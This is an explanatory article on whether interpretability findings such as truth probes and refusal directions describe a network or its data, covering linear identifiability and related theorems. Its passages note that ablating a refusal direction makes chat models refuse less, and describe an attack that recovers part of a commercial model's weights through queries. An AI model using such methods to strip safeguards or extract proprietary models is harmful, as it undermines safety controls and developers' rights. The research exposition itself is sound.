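# Do interpretability findings describe a network or its training distribution?

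## What is the difference between a finding about a network and a finding about its data?

Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, which sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody can simply read off from the weights what the network has learned, so interpretability researchers examine the inside of trained networks to find out. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be extracted from the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Often they could, but it is harder to say what such a result shows, and Barez, Wu and colleagues urge care in interpreting it.

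Researchers usually word a result as a fact about the network, such as "this model has a direction that separates true statements from false ones", but the result may reflect regularities in the text the network learned from. If true sentences differ from false ones in the words that tend to surround them, any network that predicts the text well may have to register the difference. In that case the researcher has learned something about the text, using the network as a measuring instrument. Other findings hold for one network but not for a second network trained on the same text.

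### How a language model turns text into probabilities

A next-token predictor is a model that, given a text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The text so far is the context. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write such a model as a pair of functions. The function f turns a context x into a list of numbers f(x), the context vector, which the network's last layer produces. The function g holds one vector g(y) for each possible next token y, the token vector. (Their own words for the two are "embedding" and "unembedding".) The probability of a token is then

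p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives the token's score, or logit. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. This operation is the softmax.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, the context is "The capital of France is", and f(x) = (2, 1). If the token vectors are (1, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "London" and (0, −1) for "banana", the logits are 3, 2 and −1, and the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

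The hidden layers, meaning all the layers before the last one, are inside f, and the formula doesn't restrict how they compute f(x). The model's predictions also depend only on differences between token vectors, because log(p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Adding the same vector to every token vector therefore leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Probes, steering and ablation

As a network processes a context, each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the layer's activations. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space along which the activations vary with some concept. Researchers work with directions in three main ways. They train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations. They steer the model, adding a vector to the activations to see how the output changes. They ablate the direction, removing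 the part of the activations that lies along it.

The best-known truth direction comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wrote thousands of short true and false statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. For each statement, they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the closing punctuation mark. They then subtracted the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones to get a vector, the truth direction. Its dot product with the activations of a new statement gives a score for how true the statement looks.

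This recipe needs no training, and in one respect it did better than the usual method, logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the examples. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is for a true statement. In the model with 13 billion weights, the subtraction direction found on city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as probes. In the 70-billion-weight model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

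Two parts of their work make it less clear that the concept is truth. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not tell "true" apart from "commonly believed". And a direction taken from text unrelated to facts, which contrasted only likely and unlikely final words, still scored 0.70 in the smaller model. Among the Spanish statements, true sentences were also more probable, so a direction for probable text could separate many of them from the false ones.

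The recipe is now widely used. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) lists uses for truthfulness, sentence plausibility and political orientation, as well as for steering. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which compared four kinds of truth probe, accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model. So the directions researchers report are mostly in hidden layers, inside f, and not in the context vectors in the softmax formula.

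The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the same pattern. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took 32 prompts that a chat model ought to decline and 32 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at a fixed position near the start of the reply. They then subtracted the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the others and scaled the result to length one, which gives a direction r. Steering replaces an activation x with x + αr, where α sets the strength, and makes the model refuse more. Ablation replaces x with x − (x·r)r, which removes the component along r, and makes the model refuse less.

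Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate what different techniques can show. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Successful steering is stronger evidence because it shows that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, though the researcher may not have found the only mechanism behind refusal. Roughly half of the 186 claims they reviewed, from 50 interpretability papers, could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Their analysis concerns how strong a claim the evidence supports, and even a well-supported causal claim leaves open whether the finding is about the network or its data.

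### Four things a finding may be about

A sentence of the form "the model has X" can concern any of four objects.

| The finding is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The training distribution: the text on which developers trained the model | In that text, "France" follows "Paris is the capital of" far more often than "Poland" does |
| The predictive distribution: the probabilities the model assigns, over all contexts | After "Paris is the capital of", the model gives "France" a higher probability than "Poland" |
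| The function computed in the hidden layers | A middle layer works out whether a statement is true, and later layers use the result |
| The particular weights | Neuron 347 in layer 8 responds to indirect objects |

A model's predictive distribution resembles its training distribution because training rewards the model for giving high probability to the tokens that came next. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why the match is never exact. The model's vectors have a fixed number of entries, which limits how complicated a distribution it can express. The exponential in the softmax is also never zero, so the model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including strings no one would write. The distributions of chat models differ even more from ordinary text, because developers train these models further to behave as assistants.

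Different computations can also produce identical predictions. One network might add two numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up the sum in a memorised table. If both always assign the same probabilities, we can't tell them apart from their outputs.

Finally, weights can differ while the computation stays the same. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes only their numbering. Something similar happens in practice between training runs and between models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Tigges and colleagues that found high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training, while the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. Biderman, Khan and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about neuron 347 describes an implementation detail, and that a scientific theory should describe what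 stays fixed.

Biderman and colleagues list telling findings about a network from findings about its data as an open problem, and they add that a finding can also reflect the researcher's choices. They cite experiments on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, in which single neurons and directions seemed to stand for simple concepts partly because the researchers had looked at a narrow set of sentences. The 32 prompts used to find a refusal direction are also a small sample that someone chose.

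### The test

Marconato and colleagues offer a way to partly separate findings about a network from findings about its data. The test is whether a finding in one network would also appear in every distribution-equivalent network, meaning every network with the same predictive distribution. If it would, the finding is a fact about that distribution; otherwise, it depends on how the particular network produces its predictions.

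For some findings the answer is obvious. "The model gives 'France' a higher probability than 'Poland'" passes by definition. "Neuron 347 responds to indirect objects" fails, because renumbering the neurons makes it false. The answer is less obvious for directions. They are internal, like neurons, but a mathematical result called linear identifiability shows that some statements about directions in the last layer pass.

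A pass ties the finding only to the model's predictions. Extending the finding to the training text requires assuming that the model learned that text well. A finding that fails can still be true and useful, since someone who wants to know whether a particular network is safe to deploy may care most about the facts that other networks do not share.

The test is also an idealisation. Distribution-equivalent networks may differ in depth and architecture, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) notes, but separately trained networks will almost never agree exactly, even when they are trained on the same data. Anyone applying the test to real models has to deal with networks that only nearly agree.

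### Coordinates and properties

Whether a finding holds in every equivalent network often depends on its wording. The claim that a particular vector is the truth direction is about a coordinate, while the claim that some vector separates true from false is about a property. The second claim can hold in all of these networks when the first does not.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows why with some algebra. Let h be the activations at some layer, which the next step multiplies by a weight matrix W. If we replace h with Dh, where D is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WD⁻¹, the output is unchanged because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. If adding a vector v to the old activations made the model refuse, adding Dv to the new ones has the same effect, because Dh + Dv = D(h + v). A steering vector still exists, but its numbers are different. Similarly,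 if a probe's weighted sum w·h distinguished true from false, a new set of weights gives the same sum on Dh.

Some familiar measurements of a network's representations can change even when its predictions do not. Cain changed the coordinates of the representations in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, in a way that kept every prediction the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of inputs, which measures how closely their vectors point the same way, shifted by 0.13 on average, and typically one or two of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed. A statement such as "the model represents these two images as similar" may thus depend on a choice of coordinates that does not affect what the network does.

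The distinction matters even within a single network. Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions from 11 kinds of prompt, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed a good deal, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction) and several pairs nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal. These results support the claim that some vector raises refusal, but not the claim that a particular vector is the refusal direction. Claims about what a direction does also need precise wording, because ablating the direction from safety prompts left the model refusing roughly 30–50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety.

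### An older version of the dispute

Researchers were arguing about this difference in work on feature attribution before anyone looked for truth directions in language models. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The difficulty is deciding what to assume about the inputs that are still hidden.

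*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the problem with a small example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its output is x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the method has to divide the difference of ½ between the two inputs.

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Shapley values credit each input with the change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, averaged over both orders of revealing them. Take the case where both inputs are 1. One version of the method fills in hidden inputs using the correlations in the data. Revealing x₂ first then also determines x₁, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1 and x₂ gets a credit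 of ½. Revealing x₂ second changes nothing, so its average credit is ¼, and x₁ gets ¼ by the same reasoning. The other version draws hidden inputs independently of the revealed ones. Revealing x₂ then never changes the expected output, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets ½. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the second version is right because the model does not use x₂.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right choice between the two depends on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model to predict whether loan applicants would default, then changed each applicant's features in the order that each method ranked them. Following the ranking from the method that ignores correlations lowered the predicted risk much faster. A rejected applicant would want to know how to lower that risk, so the explanation should be true to the model.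 They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The method that follows correlations recovered more of the 40, because the model had arbitrarily picked some genes from groups that vary together and neglected the rest. An explanation meant to find the relevant genes should therefore be true to the data.

In the gene experiment, when the researchers switched to a training method that itself spreads weight over correlated genes, the version that ignores correlations did well too. Changing how they built the model had changed what they could learn about biology from a finding about the model.

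In the tiny example, the test compares a model whose output is x₁ with one whose output is x₂. The two models agree on every input that occurs in the data. The version that follows correlations gives x₁ and x₂ ¼ each in both models, while the other version gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. The first result therefore describes the predictions the models share, while the second distinguishes one model from the other.

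The two models do disagree on an input such as (1, 0), which never occurs. Critics of the version that ignores correlations have long objected that it evaluates models at such impossible points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes both camps, now alongside a compromise that intervenes on inputs but stays within realistic combinations. For language models, the same choice concerns which contexts two models must agree on. Agreement on all the text that people write is a weaker condition than agreement on every possible string of tokens, which the standard form of linear identifiability assumes.

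## What do a model's predictions determine about its last layer?

Cain's algebra shows that changing the coordinates of a network's representations doesn't change its predictions if the next weights change to match. The converse, called linear identifiability, holds for the last layer of a next-token predictor. If two models have context vectors with the same number of dimensions, use all the dimensions of their last layer, and make the same predictions on every context, then their context vectors can differ only by a change of coordinates.

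In statistics, a model is identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer changes the parameters but not the distribution. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that a large family of models meets a weaker standard, in which the distribution has to determine only the functions f and g, and only up to a linear map.

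### Deriving the result

Choose any token y₀ as a reference, and recall the log ratio between any other token y and y₀:

log(p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The sum over the vocabulary is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. The left side contains only predictions, and the right side contains only vectors inside the model. Now suppose a second model, with vectors f′(x) and g′(y), makes the same predictions. Its log ratios are the same numbers, so

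f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for every context x and every token y.

One such equation gives away little about f(x), only its dot product with a single vector. But there is an equation for every token. If the context vectors have d entries, we can pick d tokens besides the reference and write their differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the rows of a d-by-d matrix T. Multiplying T by f(x) produces a list of d log ratios. If T′ is the same matrix for the second model, the d equations become

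T f(x) = T′ f′(x).

If T has an inverse, we can multiply both sides by it to get

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = T⁻¹T′.

The matrix A depends only on token vectors, not on the context x, so the same A converts the second model's context vector into the first model's for every context. For models whose vectors have 768 entries, the 768 × 768 entries of A (about 590,000 numbers) are enough to relate the two last layers on any text, however differently the two networks compute their vectors.

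The token vectors follow from the same equation. Replacing f(x) with A f′(x) and moving A to the other side of the dot product gives

f′(x)·Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)),

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If the second model's context vectors span the whole space, two vectors that have the same dot product with all of them must be equal. Therefore g(y) − g(y₀) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

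Conversely, Cain's change of coordinates works for any invertible A. Infinitely many last layers, one for each choice of A, therefore produce the same predictive distribution, and under the conditions above no others do.

Even for a single model, the equation T f(x) = (a list of d log ratios) means that the context vector holds the same information as d numbers that anyone can compute from the model's output. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to compress the output, which has one probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method converts the probabilities into log ratios and keeps only d of them, as many as the context vector has entries. These d log ratios equal the context vector multiplied by an unknown matrix, and they lose no information from the full output.

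### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: a, b and a reference token r, whose token vector is (0, 0) in both models. In model 1 the token vectors are (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b. In model 2 they are (2, 0) for a and (1, 1) for b. The models assign these vectors to three contexts:

| Context | Context vector in model 1 | Context vector in model 2 | Logits of a, b and r in both models |
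|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 |
| Context 2 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Context 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |

For example, after context 2, model 2 gives token a the logit 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × 0 = 1 and token b the logit 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0. All nine logits are the same in both models, so the probabilities are too. After context 1, both models give about 67% to a, 24% to b and 9% to r.

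In model 1, the rows of T are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so T is the identity matrix and A equals T′, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). A turns a vector (u, v) from model 2 into (2u, u + v). Applied to (0.5, −0.5), it gives (1, 0), which is model 1's vector for context 2.

The two models make the same predictions, but the angles between their vectors differ. The vectors for contexts 2 and 3 lie at 90 degrees in model 1 and at 135 degrees in model 2. A researcher who measured their cosine similarity would report 0 for model 1 and −0.71 for model 2, and might conclude that the two contexts are near-opposites only in model 2. The token vectors for a and b also lie at 90 degrees in model 1, but at 45 degrees in model 2. No prediction depends on any of these angles. Some relations between vectors are the same in both models, since a linear map preserves sums and multiples. For example, in both models the vector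 for context 1 is twice the vector for context 2 plus the vector for context 3.

### The diversity condition

Besides equal predictions, the derivation requires T and A to have inverses. T has an inverse only if there are d linearly independent token-vector differences, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The first model's context vectors must also span the whole d-dimensional space, because otherwise A could flatten some dimension of the second model's space and have no inverse. These two requirements form the diversity condition, under which a model's context vectors and its token-vector differences must each span its whole last-layer space.

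Roeder and colleagues assumed the condition for both models. The version of the theorem in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* requires it of only one, because if the two models make equal predictions, the other must satisfy it too.

A model needs at least d + 1 tokens to produce d independent differences. An image classifier with ten classes and 64 entries in its last layer therefore always fails, because ten class vectors have at most nine independent differences. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 50,000 tokens and context vectors of at most a couple of thousand entries.

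A large vocabulary makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it, since 50,000 token vectors could all lie in a small subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely for neural networks because developers set the initial weights at random, and random vectors fall into a smaller subspace with probability zero. The argument is weaker after training, which could in principle push the vectors towards fewer dimensions, so it's worth checking trained models.

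Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) came close to such a check in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, although their aim was to find out how much an outsider could learn about a commercial model by querying it. They sent a model more random prompts than its context vectors have entries and collected the logits in a table. The number of independent columns in that table can't exceed the number of entries in a context vector, which is the width of the last layer. It equals the width only if the context vectors and the token vectors both span the whole space.

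Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models of known width. In five of them, the count was within one of the true width, including 4,096 out of 4,096 for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 but a count of only 757, and they concluded that it uses only 757 dimensions. The diversity condition concerns differences between token vectors, which can span one dimension fewer than the vectors themselves, so a count this close to the width doesn't settle exactly whether the condition holds. For most of these models, the condition holds or comes within a dimension of holding, but the smallest GPT-2, a widely studied model, violates it.

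For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues used their attack to recover the token vectors in the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear map. They tested the method on the open models by finding the linear map that best fitted their reconstruction to the true token vectors. The remaining error was less than a hundredth of the error of a randomly initialised matrix.

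They also found that the unknown part may be smaller than linear identifiability suggests. In principle, someone could narrow it down to a rotation or reflection, which preserves the angles between token vectors, but they have no efficient way to do this. The two results are compatible because linear identifiability allows f to be any function, so every invertible A gives another valid model. A particular architecture can produce only some functions, so many of those other models may not exist within it. The angles in the two-dimensional example are therefore arbitrary if f can be any function, but they may not be if the architecture is known.

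### What Roeder, Metz and Kingma found in trained models

Roeder and colleagues proved the result for any model that has the softmax form, which includes many image classifiers as well as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The result doesn't cover word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, because word2vec applies a further nonlinear function to the scores. The idea comes from earlier work on recovering the hidden sources of mixed signals, where Hyvärinen and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2018. Khemakhem and colleagues published a closely related result in the same year as Roeder and colleagues. The proof is short, and the new step was to apply it to the kinds of model that people were using.

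Roeder and colleagues also tested how closely trained models approach the theorem's conclusion. They used the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is exactly a linear transform of another and 0 when the two are unrelated.

The first experiment was a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions. Points in a plane belonged to 18 classes, and the labels came from a network with the same architecture as the ones being trained, so a perfect fit was possible. Two networks trained from different random weights ended up with last layers that were nearly linear transforms of each other. The score for this similarity reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

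The second experiment used small photographs. Each network saw a patch from the top half of an image and had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half. The score between pairs of networks rose with more training, more data, and wider hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units.

Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the last layer and three earlier layers across every pair of models. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. This fits the theorem, which constrains only the last layer, but doesn't test it directly, because the four models make different predictions. Their context vectors also have different lengths, from 768 to 1,600 entries, so no invertible matrix could convert one model's vectors into another's. The researchers therefore reduced each model's vectors to the same number of principal components,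 the directions in which the vectors vary most, before comparing them.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives another proof for the last layer and shows what changes when a model adds a bias to each token's score, a constant that doesn't depend on the context. If we add the same vector b to every context vector, each token's score changes by b·g(y), and we can cancel that change by subtracting b·g(y) from the token's bias. Predictions therefore determine the context vectors only up to an affine map, f(x) = A f′(x) + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a shift. Roeder and colleagues had handled biases by appending a 1 to every context vector, which leads to the same conclusion. The shift matters little in practice for linear probes, which can compensate by moving the threshold at which they switch from one answer to the other.

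### Models of different widths

Marconato and colleagues removed both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same width. They started from the fact that a model's last layer may have components that never affect its predictions.

Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences from the first token are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only the vertical axis, so the model fails the diversity condition. The first entry of a context vector adds the same amount to all three logits, and the softmax cancels it, so the contexts (3, 1) and (−7, 1) both give probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%. A second model could add a wave-like distortion to the first entry of every context vector, as Marconato and colleagues do, and still make the same predictions. No linear map would convert its context vectors into the original ones.

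A one-dimensional model could have the same predictive distribution as the two-dimensional one. Its context vector would be just the second entry of the two-dimensional context vector, and its token vectors would be the numbers 0, 1 and −1. The original theorem can't be used to compare these two models.

For the general case, let F be the space that the context vectors span and G the space that the token-vector differences span. Any part of a context vector at right angles to G contributes nothing to a log ratio, and neither does any part of a token-vector difference at right angles to F. So Marconato and colleagues project G onto F to get a space M, and F onto G to get a space N. The log ratio depends only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of g(y) − g(y₀) in N. The spaces M and N always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of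 the model. In the example with three tokens it is 1.

Effective complexity is the number of linearly independent columns in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each entry is the log ratio of that token's probability to the reference token's. Effective complexity is therefore a property of the predictive distribution, even though its definition refers to vectors inside the model. The count of 757 for the smallest GPT-2 measures it to within a dimension or so.

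Marconato and colleagues call two models extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and their vectors are related by two linear maps. The first map is invertible and converts the part of each context vector in one model's M into the corresponding part in the other's. The second relates the parts of the token-vector differences in N and matches the first, so that every log ratio stays the same. Their main theorem is that two models have the same predictive distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The models may have different widths, and neither has to satisfy the diversity condition. When the widths are equal and one of the models satisfies the condition, M and N fill the whole space and the theorem reduces to f(x) = A f′(x).

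A wider model can therefore match a narrower one exactly only if it leaves some of its dimensions unused. Pythia is a family of open models that share a vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues counted 4,096 independent dimensions in its 6.9-billion-weight version. The 1.4-billion-weight version is only 2,048 dimensions wide, so the two models can't have the same predictive distribution, whatever their developers trained them on.

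The theorem does not constrain the components outside M. In the example with three tokens, the first entry of each context vector could record whether the context contains an even number of words. A linear probe on that model's last layer would then distinguish even from odd contexts perfectly, but a model with identical predictions might not encode the distinction anywhere. Such a finding would describe one network rather than its predictions.

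It isn't clear how much trained models use this freedom. Marconato and colleagues point out that plots of context vectors along their top principal components often show tidy patterns, such as parallel lines between related words. Large distortions in the idle components would dominate such plots and hide the patterns, so the idle components in these models are probably small. Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which follows from the theorem: developers may happen to choose widths at which the diversity condition holds, or the architecture and training algorithm may favour models without such distortions.

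### What the theorem assumes

The standard requirement that two models agree on every possible context is stricter than the proof needs. The proof converts context vectors one context at a time, so if two models agree on ordinary text and disagree on gibberish, the relation f(x) = A f′(x) still holds for ordinary text, as long as the context vectors for that text span the space. The relation fails for the contexts on which the models disagree. But the models must agree exactly on the contexts where the theorem applies. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can come very close to agreeing, by a common measure, and still have dissimilar context vectors.

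Training would produce exact agreement only in an ideal case. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes that case as perfect optimisation on infinite data, where every training run would give the same last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

The two models must share a vocabulary, because the derivation compares their probabilities for the same tokens. This excludes many pairs of models that people would like to compare, since developers often split text into tokens differently. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold, under suitable conditions, for the tokens two vocabularies share, but they haven't proved it. One difficulty is that a shared token may play a different role in each vocabulary. If one vocabulary has a single token for "unbelievable" and the other has to build the word from pieces, the second model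 will give "un" more probability where the word begins, even if both models predict the same word.

Finally, the theorem covers only the last layer. The proof starts from the fact that each log ratio is a dot product between the context vector and a fixed vector for each token. Activations in an earlier layer pass through several nonlinear steps before they reach the logits, so no such equation connects them to the predictions and the proof does not apply.

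## Which findings must be shared by all models that make the same predictions?

Linear identifiability relates the vectors of two models, but researchers usually report findings about directions, probes and steering. Marconato and colleagues connect the two by defining several "linear properties" of a model's last layer and asking whether models with the same predictive distribution can differ in them. They prove that if a property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, either all of these models have it or none do. The theorem doesn't show that any model has such a property.

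### Parallel differences between tokens

In many language models, the vector g("easy") − g("easiest") is nearly parallel to g("lucky") − g("luckiest"). This has a consequence for the models' predictions, because a log ratio is the dot product of the context vector with such a difference. If the first difference is exactly β times the second, then for every context s

log(p(easy|s)/p(easiest|s)) = β · log(p(lucky|s)/p(luckiest|s)).

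With β = 1, any context that makes "easiest" 20 times as likely as "easy" must also make "luckiest" 20 times as likely as "lucky".

The converse holds if the context vectors span the whole space. If the log ratio of "easy" to "easiest" is β times that of "lucky" to "luckiest" in every context, then the vector (g(easy) − g(easiest)) − β(g(lucky) − g(luckiest)) has a dot product of zero with every context vector. When the context vectors span the space, this vector must be zero, so the differences are parallel. Otherwise, the differences may also have components orthogonal to every context vector, and these need not be parallel.

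For example, suppose two models have the same two-dimensional context vectors, all with 0 as their second entry. In the first model, two token-vector differences are both (1, 0). In the second, one is (1, 0) and the other is (1, 5). The models make identical predictions because the 5 is always multiplied by 0, but the differences are parallel in the first model and 79 degrees apart in the second. Marconato and colleagues prove that parallelism must match across equivalent models only within the space N, the part of the token-vector differences that affects predictions.

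Ordinary English doesn't meet the requirement of exact proportionality in every context. After "Take it", the word "easy" is far more likely than "easiest", but "lucky" has no comparable advantage over "luckiest". A model that predicts English well can therefore have only roughly parallel differences. The definition also doesn't depend on meaning, so the differences between strings of random characters could be parallel too. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the meaningful cases reflect regularities in how people write, but their theorem doesn't depend on where the regularities come from.

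### Reading an answer before the question

Probes require a more elaborate definition, which Marconato and colleagues adapt from work by Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001. In that work, entities are vectors and relations are matrices, so multiplying the vector for "Jimi Hendrix" by the matrix for "plays" gives the vector for "the guitar".

In a next-token predictor, the entity becomes a context s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and the relation becomes a query q, such as "What is the written language?" Write s + q for the context followed by the query. A model has relational linearity for q if there are a matrix R and a vector c such that, for every context s,

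f(s + q) = R f(s) + c,

at least in the part of the space that decides between the relevant answers. The vector f(s) comes from the text alone, before the question. To get the vector that produces the answer, the model may run the text and the question through dozens of nonlinear layers, but under relational linearity a single linear map gives the same result for every text.

Now take the query "Is the text written in English?", with the answers "yes" and "no". The log ratio of the two answers is

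log(p(yes|s + q)/p(no|s + q)) = f(s + q)·(g(yes) − g(no)) = w·f(s) + b,

where w = Rᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b = c·(g(yes) − g(no)). The right-hand side is a linear probe on f(s). Its score is the log odds that the model would answer "yes" if someone appended the question. A score of 2, for instance, means that "yes" would get 88% of the probability that the model divides between the two answers. Marconato and colleagues call this relational linear probing.

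It's easy to see why equivalent models must share this property when they have the same width and satisfy the diversity condition. Substituting f(x) = A f′(x) into the definition gives

f′(s + q) = (A⁻¹RA) f′(s) + A⁻¹c,

so the second model also has relational linearity, with a different matrix and a different constant.

Under the diversity condition, f(s) is a linear function of d log ratios between the probabilities of possible next tokens after s. The probe's score is therefore a weighted sum of those log ratios, plus a constant. So relational linear probing can be stated without vectors, as the claim that a model's next-token probabilities after a text determine, with the same weights for every text, how it would answer a question about that text. This is plausible for the question about English, because a model predicts English words after an English sentence.

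Without the diversity condition, the theorem holds only if the property does not depend on the idle components. Suppose the output of the map R depends on an idle component of f(s). A model with the square of that component in its place would make the same predictions, but the relation between f(s) and f(s + q) would no longer be linear.

### The same definition applied to truth

For a truth direction, the query would be "Is this statement true?" If one model has a relational linear probe for this query, every distribution-equivalent model has one that gives each statement the same score. The score is a linear readout of the model's own answers, so if the model answers "yes" for the false statement "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", its probe and the matching probes in all equivalent models give that statement a high score.

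Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested how close real models come to having the property. They asked two chat models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, to classify about 9,000 of Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. They then trained a linear probe on activations from the statement alone to predict the probability the model had given each answer. The probe never received the correct labels.

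The table shows F1 scores for the middle layer of each model. F1 measures accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and a probe trained on shuffled activations scored about 0.5.

| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe compared with the model's answers | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Probe compared with the truth | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Model's answers compared with the truth | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The probe was about as accurate as the model. It matched the model's answers better than it matched the truth because it was trained on those answers. The more informative result is that a linear function of the statement's activations could match them so closely.

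The difference between the two targets is clearer in a test of whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion. Llama's answers scored 0.63, slightly worse than always guessing the more common category, yet a probe matched those answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence in this test. A probe can fit constant answers by setting all its weights to zero, so Valer and colleagues treat such cases as trivial.

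These experiments match the theorem only loosely. Valer and colleagues put the question before the statement rather than after it, and most of their results come from middle layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The probabilities generally fitted less well in the last layers, particularly for Gemma. The fit was also approximate, whereas the theorem concerns exact equality.

### Converting directions and probes between models

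The consequences for steering, ablation and the other tools follow from f(x) = A f′(x) with a little algebra, assuming that the two models have the same width and satisfy the diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues don't work through the tools one by one.

A direction such as a difference of means converts as in Cain's algebra, so v in model 1 becomes v′ = A⁻¹v in model 2. A linear probe's weights w instead become w′ = Aᵀw, which gives the same scores in both models: w·f(x) = w·A f′(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x). This applies to any linear probe, including one trained on human labels of which statements are true. If such a probe reaches 90% accuracy on one model's last layer, every equivalent model has a last-layer probe that also reaches 90%.

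In the earlier two-dimensional example, A turns a vector (u, v) from model 2 into (2u, u + v). The direction (1, 0) in model 1 therefore becomes (0.5, −0.5) in model 2. The vector for context 1 is (2, 1) in model 1 and (1, 0) in model 2, and both models give tokens a and b logits of 2 and 1.

Steering along corresponding directions has the same effect on the next token in both models. In model 1, adding (1, 0) to the vector for context 1 gives (3, 1). In model 2, adding (0.5, −0.5) gives (1.5, −0.5). Both results produce logits of 3 and 1.

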